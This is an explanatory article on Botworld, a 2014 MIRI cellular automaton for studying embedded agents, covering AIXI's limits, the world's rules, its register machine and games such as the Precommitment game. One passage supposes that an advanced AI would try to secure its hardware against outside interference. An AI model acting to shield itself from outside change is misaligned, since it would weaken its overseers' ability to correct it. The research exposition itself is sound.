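# Botworld: a cellular automaton for studying agents that are part of their world

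## Why Botworld was built

Botworld is a small simulated world for studying artificial agents that are part of the environment they act on. Robots move on a grid of squares, pick up items and meet other robots. They are made of the same kinds of parts that can be found on the grid, and each carries a simple computer that runs its program. Other robots can read that program, take the robot apart or rebuild it as something else.

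Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote Botworld for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the mathematical theory of safe AI. They had built the system in the weeks before Soares started full-time at MIRI on 1 April 2014, while he was winding down his previous job. MIRI (2014) released it on 10 April as a technical report, *Botworld 1.0*, in the form of a "literate" Haskell file, which people can read as a paper and run as a program. One reader was copying the code out of the PDF by hand, and on 11 April Soares (2014) posted *Illiterate Botworld*, which contains the program without the surrounding prose. Version 1.1, with clearer displays and four new games, followed within weeks.

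MIRI's *Botworld* page, the instructions that came with the code, contrasts the system with "classical" models of AI, in which an agent interacts with its environment only through input and output channels. Most of the reasons for building Botworld come from this difference.

### Agents outside the world

The standard agent framework divides the universe into an agent and an environment, which take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation, usually with a reward. Nothing else passes between them. The agent chooses each action based on the whole history so far, using a rule called its policy. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, normally assume this framework.

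The best-known idealisation of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computable one and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment $\nu$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The chance that AIXI assigns to a series of observations $o$, given its own actions $a$, is then a weighted sum over all these environments:

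$$\xi(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$$

As its history grows, AIXI gives less weight to environments that predict its observations badly. At each turn, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under the updated weights. No computer can run AIXI. Orseau and Ring pointed out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an agent built to the definition would compute forever and never act. Hutter therefore also described AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs of at most length *l* and runs each for at most *t* steps.

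In both versions the agent stands outside the world it reasons about. Soares and Fallenstein compared this to the dualism of Descartes, who held that mind and matter were separate substances. They used the term "Cartesian boundary" for the assumed separation between agent and world, which only inputs and outputs cross. They gave the example of a real computer in a room that gets hot enough to cause errors in the computer's memory. An agent that reasons within the standard framework, they argued, has no way to understand that its environment could interfere with its own computations. Orseau and Ring had warned that an agent may tend toward very risky behaviour if it does not recognise that something outside it might alter its memory.

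The boundary also prevents the environment from inspecting the agent. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) states the assumption that, given the past and AIXI's current decision, the environment's output cannot depend on AIXI's policy. Two agents that take the same actions must therefore get the same results, even if they chose those actions in different ways. This isn't guaranteed for real programs, because someone may read a program's source code and treat the program according to what it contains. Orseau and Ring observed that if the environment contains the agent's code, then for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1, so no learning agent can do as well as all others in every environment.

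Size is another difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, notes that an agent like AIXI has to be larger than its environment, whereas an embedded agent, whose body and computation are part of the world it acts on, is smaller than its environment and made of similar stuff. AIXI also considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is not in that class. If the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and the usual proofs about its performance no longer apply.

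Some readers of the Botworld announcement disputed its claim that an AIXI-like agent would be "unable" to understand interference with its own computations. One thought it fairer to say that such an agent starts out with no model of itself as a physical thing and would have to build one, much as people who believe in an immortal soul can learn otherwise. Another pointed out that AIXI can represent something close to its own death by hypothesizing that, after some event, its inputs turn to static and the world ignores its outputs. These objections have some force, because AIXI's hypotheses cover every computable pattern of observations. But damage doesn't always silence a computer. Heat may instead leave it running a slightly different program that acts in ways the old one never would have, and AIXI's equations can't represent that change. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in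 Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI assumes that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

How serious this problem was for AIXI was less settled than the tone of the 2014 discussion might suggest. The most obvious fix is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations, as if both were events in the world. Eleven years after Botworld, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* reported that nobody seemed to have analysed this fix in detail, and that people usually assumed without proof that it would fail.

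### A concrete world for abstract theories

By 2014 several researchers had proposed theories of agents without the Cartesian boundary. Soares and Fallenstein named three lines of work that Botworld was meant to illustrate.

- Space-time embedded intelligence, from Orseau and Ring, makes the environment itself run the agent's program, so that the environment decides how much computation the agent gets and may change or destroy it. The only real choice left is which program to put there at the start.
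- Vladimir Slepnev's models of updateless decision theory treat the universe as a computer program and the agent as a subprogram inside it. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* the agent knows the source code of both, looks for proofs of the form "if I do this, the universe pays that much", and takes the action with the highest proven payoff.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's tiling agents build successors, that is, programs or machines that act in their place, and try to prove beforehand that these will pursue the same goals.

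Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes tiling agents hard to build. A sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. So a parent that reasons in such a system cannot conclude that its child's actions are safe merely because the child will have proved them safe in the same system. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, still describe this as a serious obstacle for agents that act on proofs, though they sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. Fallenstein and Soares were working on the same problem when they built Botworld. Less than a month after its release, MIRI (2014) published their working paper on problems of self-reference in Orseau and Ring's framework.

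All of this is hard to picture. Slepnev's agent consults an oracle that can tell whether any given program will ever halt, which no computer can do, and Orseau and Ring's definition requires a probability distribution over the behaviour of the entire universe. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a setting in which a problem could be specified completely, and the main benefit they claimed for Botworld was concreteness. Someone who suspects an obstacle can write a game, with every rule specified, in which the obstacle appears. Someone with a proposed design for an agent can imagine it running in a robot and look for the odd cases where it fails. Soares and Fallenstein also hoped Botworld would help them explain their work to other people, who could look at a grid with two robots on it instead of a page of logic.

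Botworld was built as a cellular automaton for studying agents that are part of their world. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in some state, that changes in discrete steps. At each step, the same rule sets every cell's new state based on its old state and those of its neighbours. In the most famous example, John Conway's Game of Life, a cell is either live or dead. Botworld's cells have many more possible states. Each is either a wall or a square that can contain any number of robots and items, and every robot has a computer that runs for a limited time at each step.

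### A boundary that robots can break

Botworld keeps the Cartesian boundary, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged. Robot parts are basic objects in this world, and the registers that hold a robot's program and data do not break down into anything smaller, so a robot's thinking is still a different kind of thing from the floor it stands on. What mattered to them was that the boundary is breakable, because other robots have commands for inspecting, dismantling and rebuilding a robot.

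They had two real-world effects in mind and treated each differently. The first is the world's effect on the agent. Someone can change the contents of a computer's memory by heating it with a desk lamp, but this seldom happens, and most of the time a program runs as if nothing outside could affect it. They expected an advanced AI to use this by trying to secure its hardware for some period and reasoning during that time as though the outside world could not interfere. Botworld includes a crude version of the problem, since a robot must account for other robots that may destroy it.

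The other effect runs from the agent to the world. Every computation gives off waste heat, so a program always affects its surroundings in ways other than its official output. Soares and Fallenstein thought these side effects were usually too unpredictable for an AI to gain anything by carefully choosing its pattern of waste heat, although it would still have to make sure that they made no expected difference to its goals. Botworld replaces this problem with an easier one, in which another agent may read the robot's source code.

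Botworld is a big simplification. It has no heat or stray errors, and a robot's computation reveals information only to a robot that inspects it. The Botworld paper acknowledges that the model is unrealistic and that a theory that copes with it might well fail on the harder problems of real embedded agents. It defends the model as simple to reason about while still containing some of the difficulties those agents face.

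Soares and Fallenstein also tried to guard against one way the simplification could mislead. A theory of embedded agents that worked in Botworld only because robots have a special status there would be no use in our world, where computers have no special status in the laws of physics. So they aimed for a world that somebody could in principle implement inside a lower-level system such as the Game of Life. In that version, a robot would be just a large pattern of live and dead cells, and its boundary would be a matter of description. They wanted any theory that applied to Botworld to carry over straightforwardly to this version. They did not build it, but they asked readers to keep it in mind when thinking about the games, and said that later releases might make robot bodies less fundamental.

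Orseau and Ring had already proposed a thought experiment in which no boundary separates the agent from its environment. The agent starts as a square patch of cells in the Game of Life, and its goal is to keep one pattern inside the patch, its "heart", intact for as long as possible while gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, come in from outside. As the cells change, the agent may move away from its original position or become hard to distinguish from its surroundings. But nobody can write an interesting program for such an agent by hand. Botworld makes its robots less completely part of their environment so that a person can program them.

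### What readers made of it

Botworld reminded several of its first readers of Core War, a programming game in which, according to Karonen's beginners' guide, programs try to destroy each other in the memory of a simulated computer. In both systems, a program is an object in the world that others can examine and overwrite. One of these readers suggested that MIRI could learn from the long experience of Core War players, who never found one strategy that beats all the others. *Core War*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, sorts the players' programs into replicators, bombers and scanners, which beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

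The same reader complained that Botworld was too complicated. He thought its robots, parts, items, inspection and especially its scoring rule did not address the problem directly. Core War is far simpler, and he thought its only flaw was that a short loop can alter a sizable share of the world so quickly that carefully studying an opponent's code is never worthwhile. It might be worthwhile if instructions had a limited reach or distant writes were slower. Another commenter blamed crowding and said that analysing the enemy would be worthwhile if the programs started a light year apart. Both remedies rely on distance. Botworld already has this, since its robots must travel from square to square, but the complaint about its number of rules is harder to answer.

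Another commenter complained that every ten years or so someone has to reinvent Tierra, a project by the biologist Tom Ray. *Tierra* (1999) describes it as a study of the mechanics of evolution. *The artificial life lesson* recounts that Ray wrote one self-copying program and some rules about resources, and that parasites, resistant hosts and cheats emerged without his designing them. The comparison fits less well than the one with Core War, because Ray wanted to see what would arise without a designer, whereas Soares and Fallenstein wanted to find out where an agent's design fails.

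Botworld also drew some enthusiasm that its creators had not sought. One reader proposed that MIRI hold a programming competition in Botworld, preferably with prizes, to attract skilled hackers and some publicity. Others wanted to run Botworld themselves. Someone who got the first example working reported that its three robots (a lifter, an aggressor and an overwriter) followed actions fixed in advance and did no reasoning. A more sceptical reader thought the robots' computers were too simple for theorem proving or complex planning, and so doubted that anyone would devise non-trivial games in which analysing other programs was an advantage. The technical report had partly conceded this, and allowed the robots' language to be replaced with an easier one where a game required it.

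So many people asked Soares what they were supposed to do with Botworld that he wrote a second post, *Exploring Botworld*, to accompany version 1.1. He blamed the confusion on his own failure to communicate. Botworld was a tool for reasoning about theories of AI, and he and Fallenstein were not trying to create a "hotbed for programming competitions". They would take an awkward situation, such as an agent having its source code read or spreading itself over several machines, reduce it to the smallest game that contained it, and ask how a given kind of agent would fare. Most of their work would involve complex agents playing simple games. Other people who studied such theories might use Botworld the same way. Anyone else was welcome to play, but he did not expect them to get much direct use out of it. He had no plans to make Botworld more than "an explanatory tool".

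A commenter on *Exploring Botworld* asked whether one could at least use Botworld for experiments, by having robots that followed rival decision theories compete and comparing their scores. The reply was that nobody knew how to program either of the theories he named in full generality. One might work out by hand what each theory recommends in a particular game and program the robots to do that, but a game simple enough for this is probably simple enough to analyse without running it.

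## How the world updates and how robots compute

Soares and Fallenstein wrote Botworld's complete rules in several hundred lines of the programming language Haskell. The rules involve no randomness, so the same grid with the same robot programs always develops the same way, and a patient person can work out a simple game by hand. The account below follows the version 1.0 code that Soares posted, except where it mentions version 1.1.

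### The grid and its contents

The world is a rectangular grid of cells, each of which is either a square or a wall. Each square has a list of robots and a list of items, and nothing can enter a wall. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and the edges wrap round, so a robot that walks off the right-hand side reappears on the left.

There are five kinds of item.

| Item | Weight | What it does |
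|---|---|---|
| Cargo | Varies | Usually worth points to a player |
| Shield | 1 | Protects the robot that carries it |
| Register | 1 | Robot part: stores data up to a fixed size |
| Processor | 1 | Robot part: has a speed, in ticks per step |
| Frame | 100 | Robot part: has a colour and a strength |

A robot consists of a frame, a processor, registers and an inventory of the items it is carrying. The frame's colour only helps to tell robots apart. The frame's strength is the greatest total weight the robot can carry, not counting its own parts. A robot surrounded by cargo may therefore have to work out which combination of items is worth the most without exceeding this limit. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so even a game with only one robot can be difficult.

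### Seven commands

A robot issues one command per step. It refers to items and other robots by their positions in the square's lists, counting from 0.

- **Move** takes the robot to a neighbouring square, unless a wall is in the way.
- **Lift** picks up an item from the floor.
- **Drop** puts down an item from the inventory.
- **Inspect** reads another robot's processor and memory.
- **Destroy** breaks another robot into its parts.
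- **Build** makes a new robot from parts on the floor and fills its registers with whatever the builder specifies.
- **Pass** does nothing.

The Build command requires exactly one frame, one processor and any number of registers. The builder does not have to be strong enough to lift these parts. Its output register must hold the whole command, including the new robot's initial memory contents, so the size of that register limits how large a program a robot can give its successor. The new robot needs at least three registers to issue commands, because robots issue them from the third.

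No command directly changes another robot's memory. To reprogram a robot, an opponent has to destroy it in one step and rebuild it in a later one. A robot can also target itself, so it can read its own program by inspecting itself, but if it is carrying a shield, the shield blocks the inspection and is lost.

### The order of events in a step

In each step, Botworld does the following for every square:

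1. It reads the command in each robot's output register and empties the register.
2. It compares all the commands and decides which ones succeed.
3. It updates the items on the floor, removing those that robots picked up or built with and adding those that they dropped. The remains of destroyed robots also go on the floor.
4. It adds robots that have arrived from neighbouring squares, then newly built ones.
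5. It writes a description of what happened into each robot's input register.
6. It removes the robots that left or died.
7. It runs each remaining robot's machine for as many ticks as its processor allows.

The machines run last in each step, so a robot chooses a command after seeing the results of one step, and the command takes effect in the next, at the same time as every other robot's. A robot therefore cannot see an attack begin and then dodge it. Whoever sets up a game also has to put each robot's first command in its output register. New robots run in the same step in which they arrive or are built.

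If a machine runs out of ticks halfway through a calculation, it continues from the same point in the next step, but by then Botworld has replaced its input. If the machine has not written a command by the time its ticks run out, the robot wastes its turn.

The input describes only the robot's own square. It contains the robot's number, a list of the robots there, what each of them did, and the items on the floor. It gives no coordinates and no view of neighbouring squares, though a robot can see which direction others came from or left in. The list shows each robot's frame and inventory but not its processor or memory. Only a successful Inspect reveals those, in a private part of the input that no other robot receives. The private part also indicates whether the robot's last command was invalid, while other robots see an invalid command as a Pass.

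The list of robots includes those that have just left or died, so a robot's program has to work out everyone's new number before it can choose a target. If the input is too big for the register, Botworld cuts off the end, which contains the private part, so a robot with a small input register can inspect another robot successfully and learn nothing from the inspection.

### Conflicts, attacks and shields

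If two robots try to lift the same item, neither gets it. The same happens if one tries to lift a part while another tries to build with it, or if both try to build with it. A Build fails completely if another robot claims even one of its parts. There is no tie-break, so being earlier in the list of robots gives no advantage. A claim counts only if it could have succeeded, so a robot too weak to lift an item cannot stop another from taking it.

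Inspect and Destroy both count as attacks. A target that moves to another square in the same step escapes and keeps all its shields, but one that tries to walk into a wall does not escape. The wrapped edges create a loophole on a grid only one row high, where the square to the north of any square is that same square. Unless the designer adds walls, a robot on such a grid can avoid every attack by moving north, even though it ends up where it started.

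For a target that stays, Botworld compares the number of attacks with the number of shields it is carrying. If there are at least as many shields as attacks, every attack fails. Otherwise every attack succeeds, so one shield gives no protection at all against two attackers. Each attack uses up one shield in either case. If $a$ robots keep trying to destroy a target that has $s$ shields and neither moves away nor finds more, they succeed in step

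$$\left\lfloor \frac{s}{a} \right\rfloor + 1$$

A robot can use shields to keep its program private for a while, but each shield takes up strength that the robot could have used to carry cargo.

Since all commands take effect together, a robot's last command still works in the step that destroys it. Two robots can therefore destroy each other, and a robot under attack can finish building its successor as it is destroyed. If a robot drops its only shield while a single opponent attacks, the shield still protects it and lands on the floor unused.

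### The register machine

Each robot contains a register machine, a simple computer whose memory is a row of numbered registers. Register 0 holds the program, register 1 the input and register 2 the output. Any other registers are free for storage.

All data, including lists, numbers, commands and programs, are binary trees in a format called constree. A tree is either Nil, which is empty, or a Cons, which joins two smaller trees. A tree's size is the number of Conses in it, and each register has a maximum size. Nothing in a tree marks what kind of data it is. The smallest non-empty tree, Cons Nil Nil, means "true" if a program reads it as a truth value, "move north" if it is in the output register, and "empty register 0" if it is an instruction in a program.

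The machine has only four instructions.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Nilify *a* | Empties register *a* |
| Construct *a b c* | Joins the trees in *a* and *b* and puts the result in *c* |
| Deconstruct *a b c* | Splits the tree in *a* and puts its two halves in *b* and *c* |
| CopyIfNil *a b c* | Copies *b* into *c*, but only if *a* is empty |

The robots' programming language has no arithmetic, so a program that adds two numbers has to take them apart bit by bit. CopyIfNil is the only conditional instruction. Researchers later replaced this language with CakeML in their own version of Botworld.

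At each tick, the machine removes the first instruction from register 0 and carries it out. The program gets shorter as it runs, and the machine stops when no instructions are left. The robot then stands still for the rest of the game unless it is destroyed. To keep running, a program must copy new instructions into register 0 before its own run out.

Suppose a robot should try to lift the first item on the floor at every step. Its programmer could set up the registers like this:

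| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | CopyIfNil 3 4 2, then CopyIfNil 3 5 0 |
| 1 | Input |
| 2 | Output |
| 3 | Nil |
| 4 | The command Lift 0 |
| 5 | A copy of the program in register 0 |

Register 3 is always empty, so both copies always happen. The first instruction puts the Lift command in the output register. The second reloads the program from register 5 so that it runs again. The program has a size of 36, so registers 0 and 5 must each hold at least 36. With a processor speed of 2 or more, the robot issues its command at every step. With a speed of 1, it spends every other step reloading and issues no command on those steps.

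If register 5 held a different program, the robot would run that one instead. This is all that self-modification requires in Botworld. A robot can use Construct to assemble a new program in a spare register and then copy it into register 0. It can also inspect another robot, use Deconstruct to extract that robot's program from the input it receives, and run it. Even a robot that never changes its behaviour has to keep replacing its program with an identical one.

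An error wipes every register in a robot's machine. Errors occur if the machine finds something in register 0 that isn't an instruction, uses a register that doesn't exist, tries to split Nil, or writes a tree too large for its register. The robot's body stays on the grid with its inventory, but it has no program left to recover with.

Inspect gives a robot a good chance of predicting what another robot will do. The inspector sees the target's memory as it was just before the target's machine ran. Since both robots are in the same square, the inspector also knows all of the input the target is about to receive, except that it might be missing the target's private input. Because nothing is random, the inspector could in principle run the target's program to find out its next command. But imitating each of the target's instructions would take many of the inspector's own, so it would need a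 much faster processor, or a target with a very short program, to finish in time for the next step. The target also finds out about the inspection immediately and may respond by changing its program.

### Tools in version 1.1

Writing programs directly in constree is tedious. Version 1.1 came with a small language called ct, which *Exploring Botworld* says makes the job "slightly less painful". Programmers can name registers in ct and use shortcuts for common operations. EXEC switches to another program by copying a register into register 0, and WRITE issues a command by copying a register into register 2. PUSH and POP treat a register as a stack. A basic compiler, ct2hs, turns ct code into Haskell code that a game can load. The shortcuts all translate into the same four instructions, so they do not let robots do anything new.

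The update also divided each step into an Environment phase, which settles the commands, and a Computation phase, which runs the machines. This did not change the rules, but it let users pause between the phases to see what had happened. The original display showed each square's most valuable items, their weights and up to two robots. The new one shows only the robots by default. During the pause, it can add arrows for movement and symbols for events such as a robot being built, inspected or destroyed.

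Version 1.1 put most of the robots' input into a single structure called an Event. This simplified the format but broke older programs that searched through the old input, so people had to rewrite them. MIRI also provided a ready-made example for people who only wanted to watch, which they could load into a Haskell interpreter and start by typing "main".

### A fight over parts

A small example shows how the rules work together. Blue, Red and Green are robots in the same square. Blue has three registers and is carrying a shield and a cargo worth $10. The only item on the floor is a cargo worth $5, which Blue is strong enough to carry and has decided to lift.

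If Red tries to destroy Blue and Green passes, Blue's one shield blocks the attack and is used up. Blue picks up the cargo and ends the step with $15 worth. Blue would be wise to leave then, because if it stays and Red attacks again, the attack will destroy it.

If Red and Green both try to destroy Blue, its single shield is not enough. Blue still lifts the $5 cargo, since all commands take effect together, but then it breaks apart and everything lands on the floor:

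| Item number | Item |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue's frame |
| 1 | Blue's processor |
| 2, 3, 4 | Three blank registers |
| 5 | The $5 cargo |
| 6 | The $10 cargo |

Blue's program is gone, because Botworld empties the registers of a destroyed robot. Green could have saved it by using Inspect instead of Destroy. Inspect would also have counted as the second attack, so Red would still have destroyed Blue, and Green would have received a copy of Blue's memory.

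In the next step, Red can issue Build [0,1,2,3,4] along with a program of its own. The new robot has Blue's colour, strength and processor speed, but it runs Red's program and starts with an empty inventory. Green can take the $10 cargo at the same time without interfering with the build.

Green can also stop Red by trying to lift one of the parts. A register is the easiest choice, as it weighs only 1. Trying to lift the frame would work only if Green had at least 100 units of spare strength. If Green tries to lift a register, neither robot gets anything and all seven items stay on the floor. The two could repeat this until the game ends.

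### How players score

Each player has a home square, or sometimes several. A player's score is the total value of everything the robots there are carrying when the game ends. Soares and Fallenstein suggested imagining that someone airlifts these robots out and gives their possessions to the player. Items on the floor and the robots' own parts don't count. Each game sets its own values for items, so a shield or a spare processor can be worth points too.

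The code does not record which player a robot belongs to. Suppose the fight took place in the home square of Red's player, and the game ended just after Green picked up the $10 cargo. Red's player would get the $10, because Green was standing in that square. For Green's player to get the $10, Green would have had to carry the cargo home first.

Soares and Fallenstein kept players separate from robots because a robot may not survive the game. In many games, a player starts by programming a single robot, but a clever program may soon spread across several robots or build a whole fleet. An opponent may also take the first robot apart and turn it into something else. If the score depended on that robot, a player who lost it would lose everything. Under Botworld's rule, the original robot can be destroyed without hurting the player's score, as long as another robot brings the cargo home.

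## Games in which a robot's own code decides the outcome

Botworld's scoring rule can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma in a single step. *Exploring Botworld* describes a game with two squares, one home to each player. Each player has a robot that starts at home with an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other. Each robot's only decision is whether to move to the other square.

If both robots move, they swap places and each player gets the other's item. If only one moves, both items end up in the same home square. The table gives the left player's score first.

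| | Right robot moves | Right robot stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Left robot moves** | $2, $2 | $0, $3 |
| **Left robot stays** | $3, $0 | $1, $1 |

A player gets $1 more if their robot stays, whatever the other robot does, but both players do better if both robots move than if both stay. The game ends before either robot can inspect the other, so only their commands matter.

The same release included a Stag Hunt, in which each of two player robots has just enough time to rob one target and get home. Either can rob a "hare" of a low-value item alone, but the "stag" has two high-value items and a shield, so the players have to attack it together. The technical report also mentions a version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle about a driver who will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller will pay afterwards. In the Botworld version, a robot simulates the player's robot and drops a valuable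 item only if the simulation shows that it will get a less valuable one in return.

### A reward for doing nothing

In the hitchhiker game, a robot's program matters because it determines what the robot will do. Soares and Fallenstein also described a case in which the program matters even when the robot's actions are the same. Another robot reads the registers of the player's robot and rewards it only if they contain the program "do nothing ever". A robot that weighs its options and then decides to stand still gets no reward, because its registers contain a different program.

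An optimality argument for agents that act on proofs fails in this case. Suppose an agent takes an action if it can prove that the action's expected utility is at least $u_{\min}$, and it can also prove that some other program $p$ would have achieved at least $u_{\min}$ in its place. In the standard framework, the agent can then achieve $u_{\min}$ too, because it can always do what $p$ would have done. This assumes that the same actions always bring the same results, which is false here because the program "do nothing ever" earns the reward but an agent that merely copies its actions does not.

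In the discussion of Botworld's release, Soares described a three-step game for AIXI. A robot with a valuable item would bring it to AIXI's home square only if AIXI's robot visited and was running the smallest program that never acts. Soares expected AIXI to visit and then do nothing, which would fail because its robot's registers would still contain AIXI instead of that program. One reader objected that AIXI is a learning agent, so nobody should expect it to do well in a short game it plays only once. Soares replied that he had assumed AIXI was already trained, and promised a fuller argument.

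### The Precommitment game

Soares made that argument with a five-step game with only two squares. The left square is the player's home. The player programs Rob, a robot that starts there with a cargo worth $1 and a register machine large enough for a very big program. Omega, the other robot, starts on the right with a cargo worth $100. Omega has enough shields that Rob cannot destroy it in time, but Rob can inspect its code.

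Omega will trade its $100 cargo for Rob's $1 cargo, but only if Rob has committed to the trade in a way that is easy to check. Simulating Rob's whole program could take far too much computation, so Omega looks only at Rob's first eight registers. It may turn away a robot that would have kept its side of the bargain, but it should never accept one that would not. Registers 0 to 2 have their usual roles as program, input and output. The other five must contain the following:

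| Register | Required contents |
|---|---|
| 3 | Nil |
| 4 | The command Drop 0 |
| 5 | A wait loop that runs register 6 when it ends |
| 6 | A program that copies register 4 to the output, then runs register 7 |
| 7 | A wait loop that can run anything when it ends |

A wait loop is a program that repeats until the output register is empty. In each step, Botworld empties this register just before it runs the robot's machine, so a robot that has issued a command can use a wait loop to pause until the next step. With these contents, Rob is certain to drop its cargo in the next step and do nothing else in the meantime. Omega doesn't care what register 7 runs afterwards or what is in the registers beyond the first eight. Those registers could hold a large, sophisticated program that takes control again after the trade.

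Omega's own program is a simple machine with four states. Botworld's order of events implies that a successful trade goes like this:

| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves right | Waits |
| 2 | Passes, with its registers ready | Inspects Rob |
| 3 | Drops the $1 cargo | Drops the $100 cargo |
| 4 | Lifts the $100 cargo | Can lift the $1 cargo |
| 5 | Moves left | Has finished trading |

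Rob's machine must have the registers ready by the end of step 1, because Omega's inspection in step 2 shows them as they were then. If Rob left during step 2, it would escape the inspection and lose the trade. A player whose Rob makes all five moves scores $100, compared with $1 if Rob stays at home.

The game's code includes a small hand-written robot that wins. By default, it plays Omega twice in a row. Soares acknowledged that the robot follows a fixed strategy and is "hardly a rational agent". He wanted to know whether a program that learns about its surroundings could find the same strategy.

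### Why AIXItl cannot win

Soares had Rob play the game repeatedly to give AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, a chance to learn. Rob keeps the contents of its registers between games if it survives. AIXItl runs on Rob's machine and uses Rob's input and output registers as its input and output channels. If Rob is at home when a game ends, AIXItl's reward is the value of everything the robots there are carrying, and otherwise it is zero.

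Soares argued that AIXItl would never get the $100, no matter how large AIXItl was or how long it trained. AIXItl chooses only what goes in register 2, but Omega checks registers 3 to 7 for particular contents. To win, Rob has to temporarily run a wait loop instead of AIXItl. AIXItl has no action that would make this switch, so it can't win even by accident. The full, uncomputable AIXI would fail for the same reason in a version of Botworld that could run it.

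Soares did not test this by running AIXItl. He asked readers to imagine it on Rob's machine, because the number of programs it has to consider roughly doubles with each extra bit of length, which makes it infeasible to run. An experiment would add little, since his conclusion depends only on how AIXItl is connected to Rob. For the same reason, the argument doesn't show how well AIXItl would choose if it had more registers to write to. The conclusion also depends on the game having no spare robot parts. If there were some on the floor, AIXItl could use the Build command to choose another robot's program, though still not its own.

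Hutter described AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length. Soares concluded that this is not true of embedded agents, because the small hand-written robot beats AIXItl. An embedded AIXItl has an extra output, its own source code, that it does not control.

### A robot that heats up

Few real situations require an agent to have particular data in particular registers. Soares therefore gave a second example, HeatingUp, in which Omega measures Rob's temperature instead of reading its code. Botworld has no heat, so HeatingUp is a thought experiment rather than a Botworld game.

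Rob can cooperate or exploit Omega, and Omega can cooperate or defect. Rob's payoff comes first in this table:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rob cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Rob exploits** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob needs a lot of computation to work out how to exploit Omega, and computation produces heat. A cautious Omega defects if Rob heats up and cooperates if Rob does not. Rob therefore gets 2 if it cooperates without much computation, but only 1 if it heats up, even if it then decides to cooperate. AIXItl always gets 1 because it searches through a huge number of programs before every action and cannot suspend the search.

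One commenter suggested that Rob could run heavy calculations in every round and still cooperate most of the time. Omega could then learn nothing from Rob's temperature, and might decide that it would lose too much by always defecting. Soares replied that other strategies might well work against other opponents, but that an ideal agent should also be able to win against an Omega that openly follows this rule.

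Another commenter pointed out that people would fail too, because nobody can make their brain stop giving off heat. Soares did not think human limits were a reason to lower the standard for an ideal agent. A third commenter thought a person could succeed with a bath of ice water or a sedative. Such a person would be deliberately reducing their own ability to think, which AIXItl cannot do.

### A wrapper around AIXItl

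Several readers thought the problem was how Soares had connected AIXItl to the robot. An AIXItl outside Botworld could easily choose a winning program for Rob. Soares agreed and said this was his point, since the failure appears only when AIXItl is inside the world. He had also considered connecting AIXItl's output to Rob's program registers. But after the first rewrite Rob might no longer be running AIXItl, so the proofs about AIXItl would no longer apply. The new program might not even have a model of its environment.

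One commenter proposed a wrapper, an outer program that would let AIXItl rewrite Rob's code and then restore it:

1. The wrapper gives AIXItl a description of Rob's machine as its observation.
2. AIXItl outputs a whole new program as its action.
3. The wrapper saves a copy of the machine, including AIXItl, in a spare register.
4. Rob runs the new program, which cannot touch the copy and must restore it at the end.

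AIXItl would remain an ordinary AIXItl whose actions were programs. The commenter wanted a programming language in which every program eventually halts, so that the copy would always come back. The commenter admitted that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and that something in the environment might interfere with the copy.

The wrapper seems to defeat the claim that no AIXItl can win this game. Omega's check leaves room for the copy beyond the first eight registers, and register 7 can run the instruction that restores it. Wait loops would need an exception to the halting rule, because they end only when Botworld empties the output register. Soares accepted that someone could probably make a variant of AIXItl useful in this way, but thought it would be easier to study self-modification with a model designed for the purpose. AIXI's equations also don't specify which wrapper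 to use, so the designer has to know beforehand that the robot's code will matter.

The hand-written robot has a similar advantage. According to another commenter, it beats AIXItl because its designer knew the rules, and an agent without that knowledge would probably rewrite itself into something useless before learning to do so safely. Botworld's rules support this. One bad instruction wipes all of a robot's registers, and Rob would never recover because it keeps its registers between games. Soares thought that an ideal self-modifying agent should eventually work out what Omega required, especially since it could read Omega's code. But he had no such agent to show, so he identified something AIXItl cannot do without showing that any other general learner can do it.

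### What AIXI can learn about itself

A longer dispute concerned Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that predicts observations by weighing all computable hypotheses. One reader doubted that humans could learn any fact about the world that Solomonoff induction cannot, unless human learning is uncomputable. The reader argued that an AIXI robot with a camera could look in a mirror, learn how its motors work and predict what would happen if they broke.

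Soares replied that his argument about the Precommitment game did not claim that the learning rule was incapable of discovering such facts. He still stood by the Botworld paper's statement that an agent like AIXI would be unable to understand interference with its own computations. His objection was to how AIXI uses what it learns. AIXI chooses its action at time $t$ by planning ahead to a final time $m$:

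$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_t + \cdots + r_m)\,\xi(o_{1:m} r_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

The sums allow for every observation $o$ and reward $r$ that the environment might send. But AIXI's own future actions appear only under "max", so the equation assumes AIXI will always be there to choose the best action. It has no term for the possibility that something changes the program so that it outputs a different action. Soares said that AIXItl might notice that its memory contents matched its calculations, yet it would not "pay a penny" to protect that memory from a cosmic ray.

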